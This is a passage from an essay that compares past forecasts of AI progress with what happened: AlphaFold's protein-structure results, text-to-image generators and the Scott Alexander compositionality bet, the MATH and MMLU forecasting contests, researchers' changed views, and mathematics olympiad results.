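| AlphaFold's 2018 gain, repeated every contest | 77 | 1 year |

These figures are approximate, because they mix averages with medians and the hardest class contains only a few dozen proteins. Still, AlphaFold 2 is ahead of schedule in every row, though never by the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a "substantial" jump. The top row's forecast of 60 was also accurate for everyone except DeepMind, since the next-best predictions scored about 62. Someone looking at the data in 2014, after a decade of almost no progress, could not have extrapolated to any date.

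If AlphaFold 2 was only a few years early, why did it astonish people who knew this chart well? Extrapolating in a straight line means assuming that the step from 70 to 87 is no harder than the step from 40 to 57. AlQuraishi reasonably but wrongly thought it was much harder, because getting the details right seemed to him a different problem from getting the fold right, and one that might need simulations of the physics.

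His two expectations can be converted into bits in the same way as the Go forecasts, by treating each as the time by which success had an even chance and assuming the same chance of success each year. Four years to a score of 85 then implies a 29% chance within two years, or 1.8 bits of surprisal when it happened. Ten years to scores above 90 implies 13%, or about 3 bits, the same as for Coulom's forecast about Go. Someone who had seen the 2018 result therefore had good reason to give a score in the high 80s perhaps a one-in-four chance in 2020, and less reason to expect near-experimental accuracy on most proteins.

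One detail from 2018 might have justified a higher figure. DeepMind discovered only halfway through that contest that it could drop its complicated folding procedure and simply minimise V. A team still finding improvements that large so late probably had more to find.

After 2020, some forecasters erred in the other direction. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) records that 127 users gave DeepMind's parent company a 90% chance of winning in 2022. DeepMind did not enter, and the question resolved as no, a loss of 3.3 bits for the crowd. An essay submitted to Metaculus had put the chance at 40%, because its author thought DeepMind was about as likely to stay out as to compete. The crowd seems to have judged the technology correctly but paid too little attention to whether DeepMind had anything left to prove.

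### Had DeepMind solved protein folding?

Many biologists objected that a contest score had turned into a claim about nature. Their objections concern both accuracy and scope.

AlQuraishi had raised the point about accuracy in 2018. GDT averages over a whole protein, so a high score can hide a mistake at the spot where a drug would bind, and drug design needs accuracy of about 1 ångström there. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 1.6 ångströms. On the other hand, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021) notes that a random newly solved structure is easier to predict than most of the contest's proteins, so the contest was a harder test than everyday use.

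AlphaFold 2 predicted one static shape for one chain. It did not show how the chain reaches that shape, how the protein moves, or how it fits together with other molecules. Lupas and colleagues concluded that DeepMind had solved the folding problem for the basic shape of most proteins, but not for anything else that the sequence encodes.

Later contests have largely confirmed that division. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores for single proteins hardly moved in 2024, probably because they had reached the limit set by errors in the experiments. The claim of 2020 has therefore held up well on this narrow problem. Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved enormously in 2022 but still fall short of experiment. For RNA, a molecule related to DNA, neural networks did no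 better than older methods, and both did very poorly unless they had a similar known structure to copy. Predictions of a protein's alternative shapes were also generally poor.

Researchers now disagree about what it will take to solve the remaining problems. AlQuraishi argued in 2020 that DeepMind had solved the central scientific problem and that most of what remained, including predicting the structures of groups of proteins, was engineering. He made an exception for the process of folding itself, and possibly for alternative shapes. Carlos Outeiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper for publication, is less hopeful. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (Outeiral, 2026), he calls AlphaFold 2 the greatest scientific advance he has witnessed, but argues that progress has since slowed because researchers have already got nearly all they can from co-evolution. Co-evolution can't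 be used for drug molecules, for example, because they have no evolutionary relatives to compare.

Outeiral's best evidence is an experiment that tested AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor that also handles drugs and DNA, along with three similar programs. Researchers took a protein that binds the fuel molecule ATP and altered its sequence to remove the side chains that hold the ATP in place. All four programs still put the ATP exactly where it had been, which suggests that they were relying on similar examples from their training data rather than calculating the forces involved. Outeiral also mentions IsoDDE, a newer system from DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, which roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases. He considers that incremental, though a doubling is hard to reconcile with the view that the field has stalled.

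AlQuraishi also predicted in 2020 that programs like AlphaFold would help crystallographers at first, then start taking work away from them after three to five years. Five years later, Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit experimental structures at a rate 45–49% higher than a baseline of structural biology research. This may be because productive laboratories adopt new tools sooner. The figure also covers every experimental method, so crystallography could be making up a smaller share of the work as electron microscopy grows. Still, there is little sign so far that structure prediction has reduced the demand for experiments.

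## Why did image generators arrive before experts expected them?

Go programs had ratings and protein programs had a contest, but there was no agreed measure of how well programs could draw a picture from a written description. People had only a general belief that machines would take over human work in a certain order, with art near the end. When OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from captions, in April 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order now looked reversed.

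### The case for art coming last

In the best-known forecast, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne of Oxford estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and put about 47% of American employment at high risk. *Machines threaten modern jobs* (2013), a summary of their work, places most arts and media jobs in the low-risk group. A 2015 follow-up, *Creativity vs. Robots*, gives the forecast's horizon as ten to twenty years, so it runs until about 2033.

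In their follow-up for the British non-profit Nesta, Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne argued that machines do well when someone can specify a problem in advance and measure performance. They expected machines to struggle with open-ended work, where nobody can say beforehand what the product should look like. Bakhshi told Fortune (2015) that creative jobs have "a very high degree of resistance to automation". His examples included artists, musicians and computer programmers.

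This argument is close to David Levy's about Go, and it failed in the same way. Nobody can write down the rules for making a good picture, but a network that learns from hundreds of millions of pictures doesn't need them. DALL-E 2 didn't refute the Oxford forecast, though, because that forecast was about jobs, and an illustrator also has to work out what the client wants and make repeated revisions. The forecast's probabilities were also less objective than they look, since the researchers had labelled a small set of occupations by hand and used a statistical model to extend those judgments to the rest.

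Statements about the technology itself were less accurate. Future Intelligence's *One third of jobs will go to robots by 2024* (2014) reports Osborne's view that AI would need many decades of development before it could handle creative tasks. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) reports that Altman, then running a startup fund, told a conference in 2014 that computers were "nowhere near" being good at cases that call for judgment, empathy or creativity. He returned to the conference nine years later with a different view.

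| Person | Date | Statement | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | September 2013 | most arts jobs at low risk for ten to twenty years | recorded forecast, but about jobs |
| Altman | 2014 | computers "nowhere near" creativity | informal expectation |
| Osborne | November 2014 | many decades before AI handles creative tasks | informal expectation |
| Altman | April 2022 | automation is going "in the opposite order" | after the event |
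| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist and AI critic | about the end of May 2022 | even a sceptic "can't help but be amazed" | after the event |
| Altman | October 2023 | creativity was "easier for AI than people thought" | after the event |

In the 2022 statement, a launch announcement titled *DALL•E 2*, Altman recalled that a decade earlier people had expected AI to affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and creative work "maybe someday". He had a product to promote, but his 2014 remark shows that he had held a similar view. DALL-E 2 itself may not have surprised him, since OpenAI had shown its first DALL-E fifteen months earlier. In the same post he wrote that Copilot, a programming assistant, was "very far from being able to create a full program", a judgment that also proved too cautious within a few years.

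### From forged faces to captions

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks in competition. The generator turns random numbers z into a picture G(z), and the discriminator looks at a picture and estimates the probability D that it is a real photograph x. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise, and the generator to lower, the quantity

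E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E means the average over many examples. By the end of the decade GANs could produce convincing photographs of people who don't exist. But the competition easily went out of balance, and a generator might settle on a few pictures that fooled its opponent and produce little else. GANs worked best on one kind of subject, and most gave users no way to ask for a particular scene in words.

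The first DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, generated pictures from written captions. One network compressed each picture into a 32 × 32 grid of codes, giving a sequence of 1,024. OpenAI then trained a language model on about 250 million captioned pictures to continue a caption with the codes for a matching picture. The program could draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado, though its pictures often looked soft and smeared. At the same time, OpenAI released CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption matches a picture.

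Diffusion models improved the pictures. Developers take a photograph x₀ and mix in random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

As the step number t rises, aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until only noise remains. A network learns to estimate the noise in xₜ. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time. Training is stable because the added noise is always known and the network doesn't have to compete against another network.

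Joining the two ideas took little more than giving the network the caption as well. The program can then estimate the noise twice, with the caption and without it, and exaggerate the difference:

estimate used = ε(no caption) + w × [ε(caption) − ε(no caption)]

Setting w above 1 makes the picture match the caption more closely but reduces variety somewhat. Progress was fast because the captioned pictures were already on the web and developers could replace one component without reinventing the others. Google's Imagen, for example, read captions with an existing language model trained only on text. *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022) reported the announcement of DALL-E 2 on 6 April. Imagen followed in May, Google's Parti in June, Midjourney in July and Stable Diffusion in August. Like the first DALL-E, Parti predicted picture codes rather than using diffusion, but its model was much larger.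 This suggests that captioned data and scale mattered at least as much as diffusion.

### Horse rides astronaut

Marcus was amazed by the pictures, but he argued in *Horse rides astronaut* that the programs still did not understand how the parts of a sentence fit together, a skill called compositionality. Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but when someone asked for a horse riding an astronaut, all four pictures were wrong. Some researchers suggested that the program had learned such scenes were implausible. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, found a wording that produced the right picture. Marcus concluded that Imagen could draw the scene and that the fault lay in how it connected language to images.

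Systematic tests supported him. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) tested the program on fourteen deliberately difficult prompts, with ten pictures for each. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct picture, but none produced ten. That October, *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, 2022) reported unreliable results on eight features of grammar, including word order and negation.

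A likely reason is how CLIP, which DALL-E 2 used to interpret captions, was trained. It learned by picking out a picture's own caption from a large batch. Knowing that the picture contains a horse and an astronaut is nearly always enough, because the batch is unlikely to contain a second caption with the roles reversed.

### A bet on five pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander thought ordinary progress would fix such mistakes. Alexander, in *My Bet*, pointed out that a newer language model already handled most of the examples Marcus had used against its predecessors. A commenter called Vitor replied that truly solving the problem looked "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence. In June 2022 they bet $100 on prompts for five pictures:

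- in stained glass, a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox that wears lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

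On 1 June 2025 they would give each prompt to the best available model ten times. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle disputes.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Imagen had passed three prompts (the cat, the llama and the basketball), Parti two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion none. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, showed the pictures to ten raters. Only the cat picture clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot in the basketball picture looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim in *Open Thread 245* and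 added it to his public list of mistakes.

Forecasters still expected a quick win. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows 85 users giving a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, in 2023. When Surge AI ran the test in January 2024, DALL-E 3 passed two of the five prompts and Midjourney passed none, so neither won. Under a 90% forecast, that result carries 3.3 bits of surprisal. Traders on another site were less confident, at 62% while they waited for the verdict. *2023 Prediction Evaluations*, one trader's review of the year, describes betting against a win at about 71% on the principle "Always know your judge." Some of the crowd's error therefore came from misjudging how strict Chen would be. Still, as with DeepMind's expected return to the protein contest, the crowd overestimated what would happen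 soon after a big surprise.

DALL-E 3's failures look systematic, as Marcus would have predicted. It got 11 of 50 pictures right, but nine of those were the cat in the top hat, and it never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth. If each picture has probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so a model that was right one time in fifteen on every prompt would have had about an even chance of winning the bet. DALL-E 3 lost even though it was right more than three times as often overall.

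By December 2024, Google's Imagen 3 had three passes by Alexander's own count. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* also describes its pictures as fairly convincing, but raises the concern that Chen might not consider the basketball red enough. On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander reports that Gwern agreed, allowing for a yellow tint over the ball.

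Alexander won the bet, but his looser forecasts were too optimistic. He had expected such problems to disappear after "a few months of future research", and guessed that a DALL-E 3 would solve them all within a year or two. Like Marcus, he had blamed the language side, and that is where the improvement came from. In GPT-4o, the model that reads the request also generates the picture, instead of passing a caption to a separate diffusion program. This design is closer to the first DALL-E than to DALL-E 2.

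### Had the models learned to compose a scene?

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (July 2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a failure, on a prompt for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth.

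Memorised prompts can't be the whole explanation. Marcus himself found that GPT-4o could draw a nightclub scene in which a red basketball sat on top of a blue frisbee that a scientist was holding, and he rated GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2. In *It's like déjà vu all over again*, he also got Google's Gemini to draw a horse riding an astronaut, though only after several failed attempts.

A rough calculation shows how both men could be right. Suppose a model gets each detail of a scene right with probability r, independently of the others. At r = 0.9, it gets every detail right in 73% of three-detail scenes but only 35% of ten-detail scenes. At r = 0.5, the figures are 13% and 0.1%. Steady improvement on single details can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on short prompts while longer ones keep failing. Real details vary in difficulty, as the llama's bell showed, but this account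 fits the results better than either mastery or memorization does. Marcus predicted that clear counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but he would need to define "easy" before anyone could score that forecast.

### The number that people tracked

Researchers did have a standard score for generated pictures, the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. They feed a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network, which turns each picture into a list of numbers. They then compare the averages μ and the patterns of variation Σ of the two sets:

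FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower score is better, and identical statistics give a score of zero. On a standard collection of captioned photographs, the score fell from about 28 for the first DALL-E to 10.4 for DALL-E 2 and 7.3 for Imagen in less than a year and a half.

FID's formula doesn't include captions, so the score would be the same if every caption were matched with the wrong picture. Imagen's FID was 30% better than DALL-E 2's, yet when Surge AI asked twenty raters which program followed the bet's prompts more accurately, they preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. FID did give some indication of how good the pictures looked, and the optimists were right about that. In Alexander's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, readers chose their favourites from fifty human and AI pictures, and the top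 two were by AI, though Alexander had selected the pictures.

Someone who extended the FID trend in 2019 could have expected better fake photographs, but would have had no reason to expect a program that generated images from captions. The first DALL-E gave them that reason in January 2021. After that, it was fairly safe to predict that pictures generated from captions would improve, but it was unclear how closely they would follow the captions. CLIP could score this automatically, but it had the same weakness with word order as the image generators it was used to evaluate. *Human Evaluation of Text to Image Models* (2022) called the lack of rigorous evaluation a critical bottleneck for the field.

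Alexander's five prompts were a small substitute. By Surge AI's strict grading, the best model tested passed one in September 2022 and two in January 2024. A straight line through those results reaches three in May 2025, and Alexander counted three five months earlier, in December 2024. Two points are too few for a reliable trend, and the projection came this close partly by luck, but the count measured what people were arguing about.

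## Why did language models surprise the people who studied them?

Researchers had plenty of good tests for language models but none for image generators. In 2021 one researcher offered forecasters money to predict how well language models would score on two of the hardest tests. Within a year, models scored far higher on both than the forecasters had predicted.

Five systems are enough to date the surprises. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, in mid-2020. Google's PaLM, three times larger again, followed in April 2022, then OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. All of them learned mainly by predicting how a text continues. Given the words so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts it to lower

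loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the word that actually came next and N is the number of words. The loss is therefore the model's average surprisal. Nobody programs in grammar, chemistry or arithmetic, but a model that has picked up some of each will predict text better. By 2020 researchers could forecast the loss of a larger model quite well. They had little idea what a model with a lower loss would be able to do.

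### The 2021 contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran the contest with his research group, which had helped create both tests. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model had answered only 6.9% of them correctly, and scores had risen very slowly with model size. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, many at university or professional level. GPT-3 had scored 44% on it, where guessing gives 25%.

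The company Hypermind recruited the forecasters, who earn money by making accurate predictions, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the contest. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over four target dates from June 2022 to June 2025, with more for the later dates (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The first date therefore had less than $1,250 in prizes per question.

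For June 2022, the forecasters' median predictions were 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. Both were far into the upper tail of the forecasters' probability distributions, and the forecasters had thought even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Their predictions were closer on two image-recognition tests. Programs improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in short videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising pictures altered to fool them.

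Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had just done a bad job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which may have made them look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, who had published his own entries, estimated a 40% chance that his range for MMLU would have included the result without this limit, but only about a 10% chance for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. They faced no such limit and were forecasting for 2026, yet they gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50.3%.

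The miss on MATH was also partly due to timing. Google published the winning model, Minerva, at the very end of June, just before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%. If Google had waited a few more days, the forecasters' 12.7% would have been recorded as too optimistic, although they would have been just as wrong about what the technology could do. Timing doesn't explain the MMLU miss, because DeepMind's Gopher model passed that forecast in December 2021, less than three months after entries closed.

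### How Minerva did it

Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, examined the sources of Minerva's improvement. Google had trained PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages with mathematical formulas, which earlier developers had often filtered out. It prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), which few people had tried when the contest began. It also had the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer, which alone added almost 17 points. A problem usually has one right answer but many possible wrong ones, so a model that is right on a third of its attempts can still get most problems right this way.

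Model size mattered much less. The largest version of Minerva was nearly nine times as big as the next largest but scored only 7 points higher, and PaLM without the extra training scored 8.8%. MATH's creators had written that substantial progress would need better algorithms, "rather than just scale", and they were right, but it was a mistake to assume that those algorithms would take years.

In 2021, MATH's short history gave no hint of a large early jump in scores, but the history of other benchmarks did. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, a test of whether a program can supply the last word of a passage, on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Scores on new benchmarks often jump sharply once people start working on them. The reader thought that even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was hindsight.

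Steinhardt had been more cautious than the forecasters. In 2021 they expected 52% on MATH by 2025, which astonished him. He wrote that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. (By early 2025 the best models were scoring about 97% on a 500-problem sample of the test.) He suspected that most of his colleagues would have done worse than he did, because his students considered him more bullish than the field. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because models were so far from being able to do it. But none of those colleagues had written down a forecast, so his view of how they would have done is only an impression.

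### The second year

After the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts, spending an hour with his research group in July 2022 to predict the scores for June 2023. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the test came out, which would have led to 85%. Since progress on new benchmarks usually slows after the first jump, he assumed 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. He also listed the obvious ways to improve Minerva, estimated how much each would add, and again got 71%. Metaculus users expected 74%, so he raised his forecast to 73%.

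| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median for June 2022 | 12.7% | 57.1% |
| **Result, June 2022** | **50.3%** | **67.5%** |
| Hypermind median for June 2023, as of July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median for June 2023 | 73% | 82% |
| **Result, June 2023** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

Hypermind's forecasters were reasonably close on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. This miss was easier to avoid, because Minerva was much better than the record-holder on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and Steinhardt had calculated that a model combining their strengths would already score about 74%.

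In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked Metaculus users and himself first, followed by the AI experts from a 2022 forecasting tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The placement of the two tournament groups is provisional, because the tournament asked about 2024 and he could compare its forecasts only with what Metaculus users expected as of 2023. Still, the superforecasters' first answers on MATH were clearly poor. They gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024, apparently because they hadn't noticed that Minerva had already reached 50%.

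A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that AI experts were worse than generalists at forecasting AI progress. He now attributed that view partly to having heard experts' opinions in hallway conversations, whereas the tournament asked them for numbers and paid them a little for accuracy. Experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than those who don't. The second year was an easier test than the first, because everyone had just watched a forecast fail. There were also only two questions, and Steinhardt himself judged any unclear result on one of them, which he called "a bit sketchy".

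His reasoning was also fairly accurate. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH happened, although he forgot that developers would train the next models on more data as well as make them bigger.

### The people who changed their minds

Few researchers enter forecasting contests, so for most of them the only evidence of surprise is what they have said. Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, collected several of these statements in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023) and concluded that most experts had underestimated progress.

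| Person | Earlier position | What changed it | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural-network pioneer | AI smarter than people is 30–50 years away or more | PaLM, GPT-4, and the way networks share what they learn | 20 years or less |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | hundreds of years to anything like a human mind | translation, answers to hard questions, poetry | "completely caught me off guard" |
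| Yoshua Bengio, neural-network pioneer | human-level AI is decades or centuries away | ChatGPT and similar systems | a few years to a few decades |
| Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | two or three years to pass a biology exam | an OpenAI model passed within months | the biggest advance since the graphical user interface |
| Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft | no recorded forecast | an early version of GPT-4 | an early, incomplete form of general intelligence |

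Hinton's reversal drew the most attention because he had spent his career on the method behind these systems. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* traces the change to PaLM, which could explain why a joke was funny. Google had shown this ability in April 2022 (The Next Web, 2022), about a year before Hinton's best-known warnings.

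Hinton's other reason was more theoretical. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he had long thought computer models were weaker than the brain. He now pointed out that when one copy of a model learns something, all the other copies can have it too, while people have to teach one another slowly. But engineers had been able to copy neural networks for decades, so PaLM and GPT-4 probably mattered because they showed how much knowledge such a network could hold.

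Hinton's memory of his old view is also imprecise. In March 2023 he told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. In May he told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. The two figures may refer to slightly different things, but nobody can check either without a dated forecast. He had been less cautious in 2016, when he expected AI to outperform radiologists within five years.

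Hinton understood the method behind language models well before its results alarmed him. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls a 2018 lecture in which Hinton explained that language programs work much better when nobody builds in any knowledge of language. Wright doubts that anyone in the 1980s, including Hinton, saw how far that idea would go.

Hofstadter's surprise is the easiest to check because he had published his doubts. In The Atlantic in January 2018, he argued that Google Translate processed text without understanding it, and gave examples of its blunders. In The Economist in June 2022, he described asking GPT-3 nonsensical questions, such as the world record for walking across the English Channel. GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes, and Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless". About a year later he spoke of "a certain kind of terror",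 and translation was among the achievements that had shaken him.

Hofstadter's 2022 test correctly showed how GPT-3 responded to nonsense questions by default, but it couldn't show what the model was able to do. Other people soon found that GPT-3 could identify most of these questions if the prompt warned that some would be nonsense. The same problem made the MATH benchmark look harder for language models than it was, since much of Minerva's gain came from asking the model to write out its reasoning and choosing its most common answer across several attempts.

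Bengio told a Senate committee in July 2023 that "I and many others have been surprised" by the leap made by systems like ChatGPT. He said this after the event, and he didn't separate surprise at what ChatGPT could do from surprise at how suddenly people started using it. His revised timeline of "a few years to a few decades" is more informative, although the range is so wide that it will be hard to prove wrong.

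### The biology exam

Gates's case is the only one with a specific task and a rough timeframe. By his own account, in mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to train a model to pass the Advanced Placement exam in biology, which American high-school students take for university credit. He expected this to take two or three years. In September, OpenAI's researchers showed him a model that got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote good answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave the exam a 5, the top grade.

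If his estimate is treated like the Go forecasts, as an even chance of success within two and a half years, it implies about a 7% chance of success within three months. That is 3.9 bits of surprisal, more than for Coulom's forecast. The figure depends on his memory, though, because he did not publish the story until the following March.

Gates also didn't know how far along OpenAI was. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so its development was well under way when he set the challenge. Even GPT-3.5, the older model behind the first ChatGPT, later scored 4 on the biology exam, a comfortable pass. Gates may have asked for something OpenAI could nearly do already, without either side having checked.

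Microsoft researchers had early access to GPT-4 and published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* in March 2023. They gave the model tasks it was unlikely to have seen in training, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for scientific diagrams, or explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. One of them, Peter Lee, told The New York Times that he had started out very sceptical. The paper is a useful description of what GPT-4 could do, but it is poor evidence of a failed forecast, because the group hadn't published a forecast. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and outsiders couldn't repeat the tests on the version the researchers had used.

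### Who had expected it?

The people with the best claim to have predicted the progress of language models worked at OpenAI. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that a model's loss falls smoothly as its size, training data and computing power increase. They expected larger models to keep improving, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on GPT-3, which is stronger evidence of that expectation than a written prediction would have been. The company later used the same approach to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

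But their forecasts covered loss, not when a model would pass a biology exam or reach 50% on MATH. OpenAI said in 2023 that some of GPT-4's abilities were still hard to predict. The 2020 paper also wrongly recommended putting most additional computing power into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind showed that models built this way were trained on far too little data.

Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued that networks trained on prediction would keep gaining more general abilities as they grew, and that most researchers were refusing to take this seriously. The essay explains much of what happened over the next three years. But Branwen wrote it after seeing GPT-3, and although he changed his mind three years before Hinton did, he said that he too had been surprised that such a large increase in size still produced gains.

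Someone who accepted the whole argument could still have been surprised if they misjudged how much companies would spend. Cotra notes that in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100–180 million. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and it had finished training before the tournament ended. Cotra found these forecasts baffling and expected many experts to be surprised again soon.

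### Surprised again in 2025 and 2026

Hinton was among the researchers who were surprised. "AI has developed even faster than I thought," he told CBS in April 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*. He now saw a good chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. In October 2026 he warned that governments might have only one or two years left to prepare, as Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports. This warning concerned when rules need to be in place, so he had not necessarily shortened his forecast again.

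The change of mind of Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, is easier to follow because he had put his earlier view in writing. In 2025 he wrote that language models were no match for top human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he wrote that they were now close. AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament that was still running. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that models and superforecasters were probably level on the institute's own benchmark.

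He still thinks his 2025 statement was probably true when he made it, but he no longer accepts the reasoning behind it. He had suspected that language models were the wrong tool for forecasting because they rarely produced new insights, but he changed his mind when they solved open mathematical problems. He had also thought that good forecasting depended on a feel for how things usually turn out, which people get from life experience. He now thinks people often use that feel as a substitute for research they don't have time to do. An AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, the system he works with read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

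He is careful about the tournament results, which he compares to exhibition matches, and he discloses that he works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, is less convinced. Its *Not So Fast* calls for a new public contest in which people and AI systems would update their forecasts over time, on questions from real decision-makers. Since both he and Good Judgment have a commercial stake in the answer, such a contest would provide better evidence than either's opinion.

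## Why did so few people forecast AI's results in mathematics?

In July 2025, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with a newer model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Researchers had asked forecasters about several of the steps in between, so there are more recorded forecasts than in any earlier case. Nearly all of them were too slow. Some who expected faster progress had noticed that a computer can check a mathematical answer, so developers can train models without waiting for human graders.

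### Gold at the Olympiad

The Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and a gold medal usually requires complete solutions to four or five. In the 2022 tournament that also covered the MATH benchmark, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had been arguing about how abruptly AI would advance, publicly recorded their disagreement on nearly the same question. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more.

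| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, earning 35 points, a gold-medal score. Google DeepMind reported the same score two days later, and Christiano accepted that he had lost.

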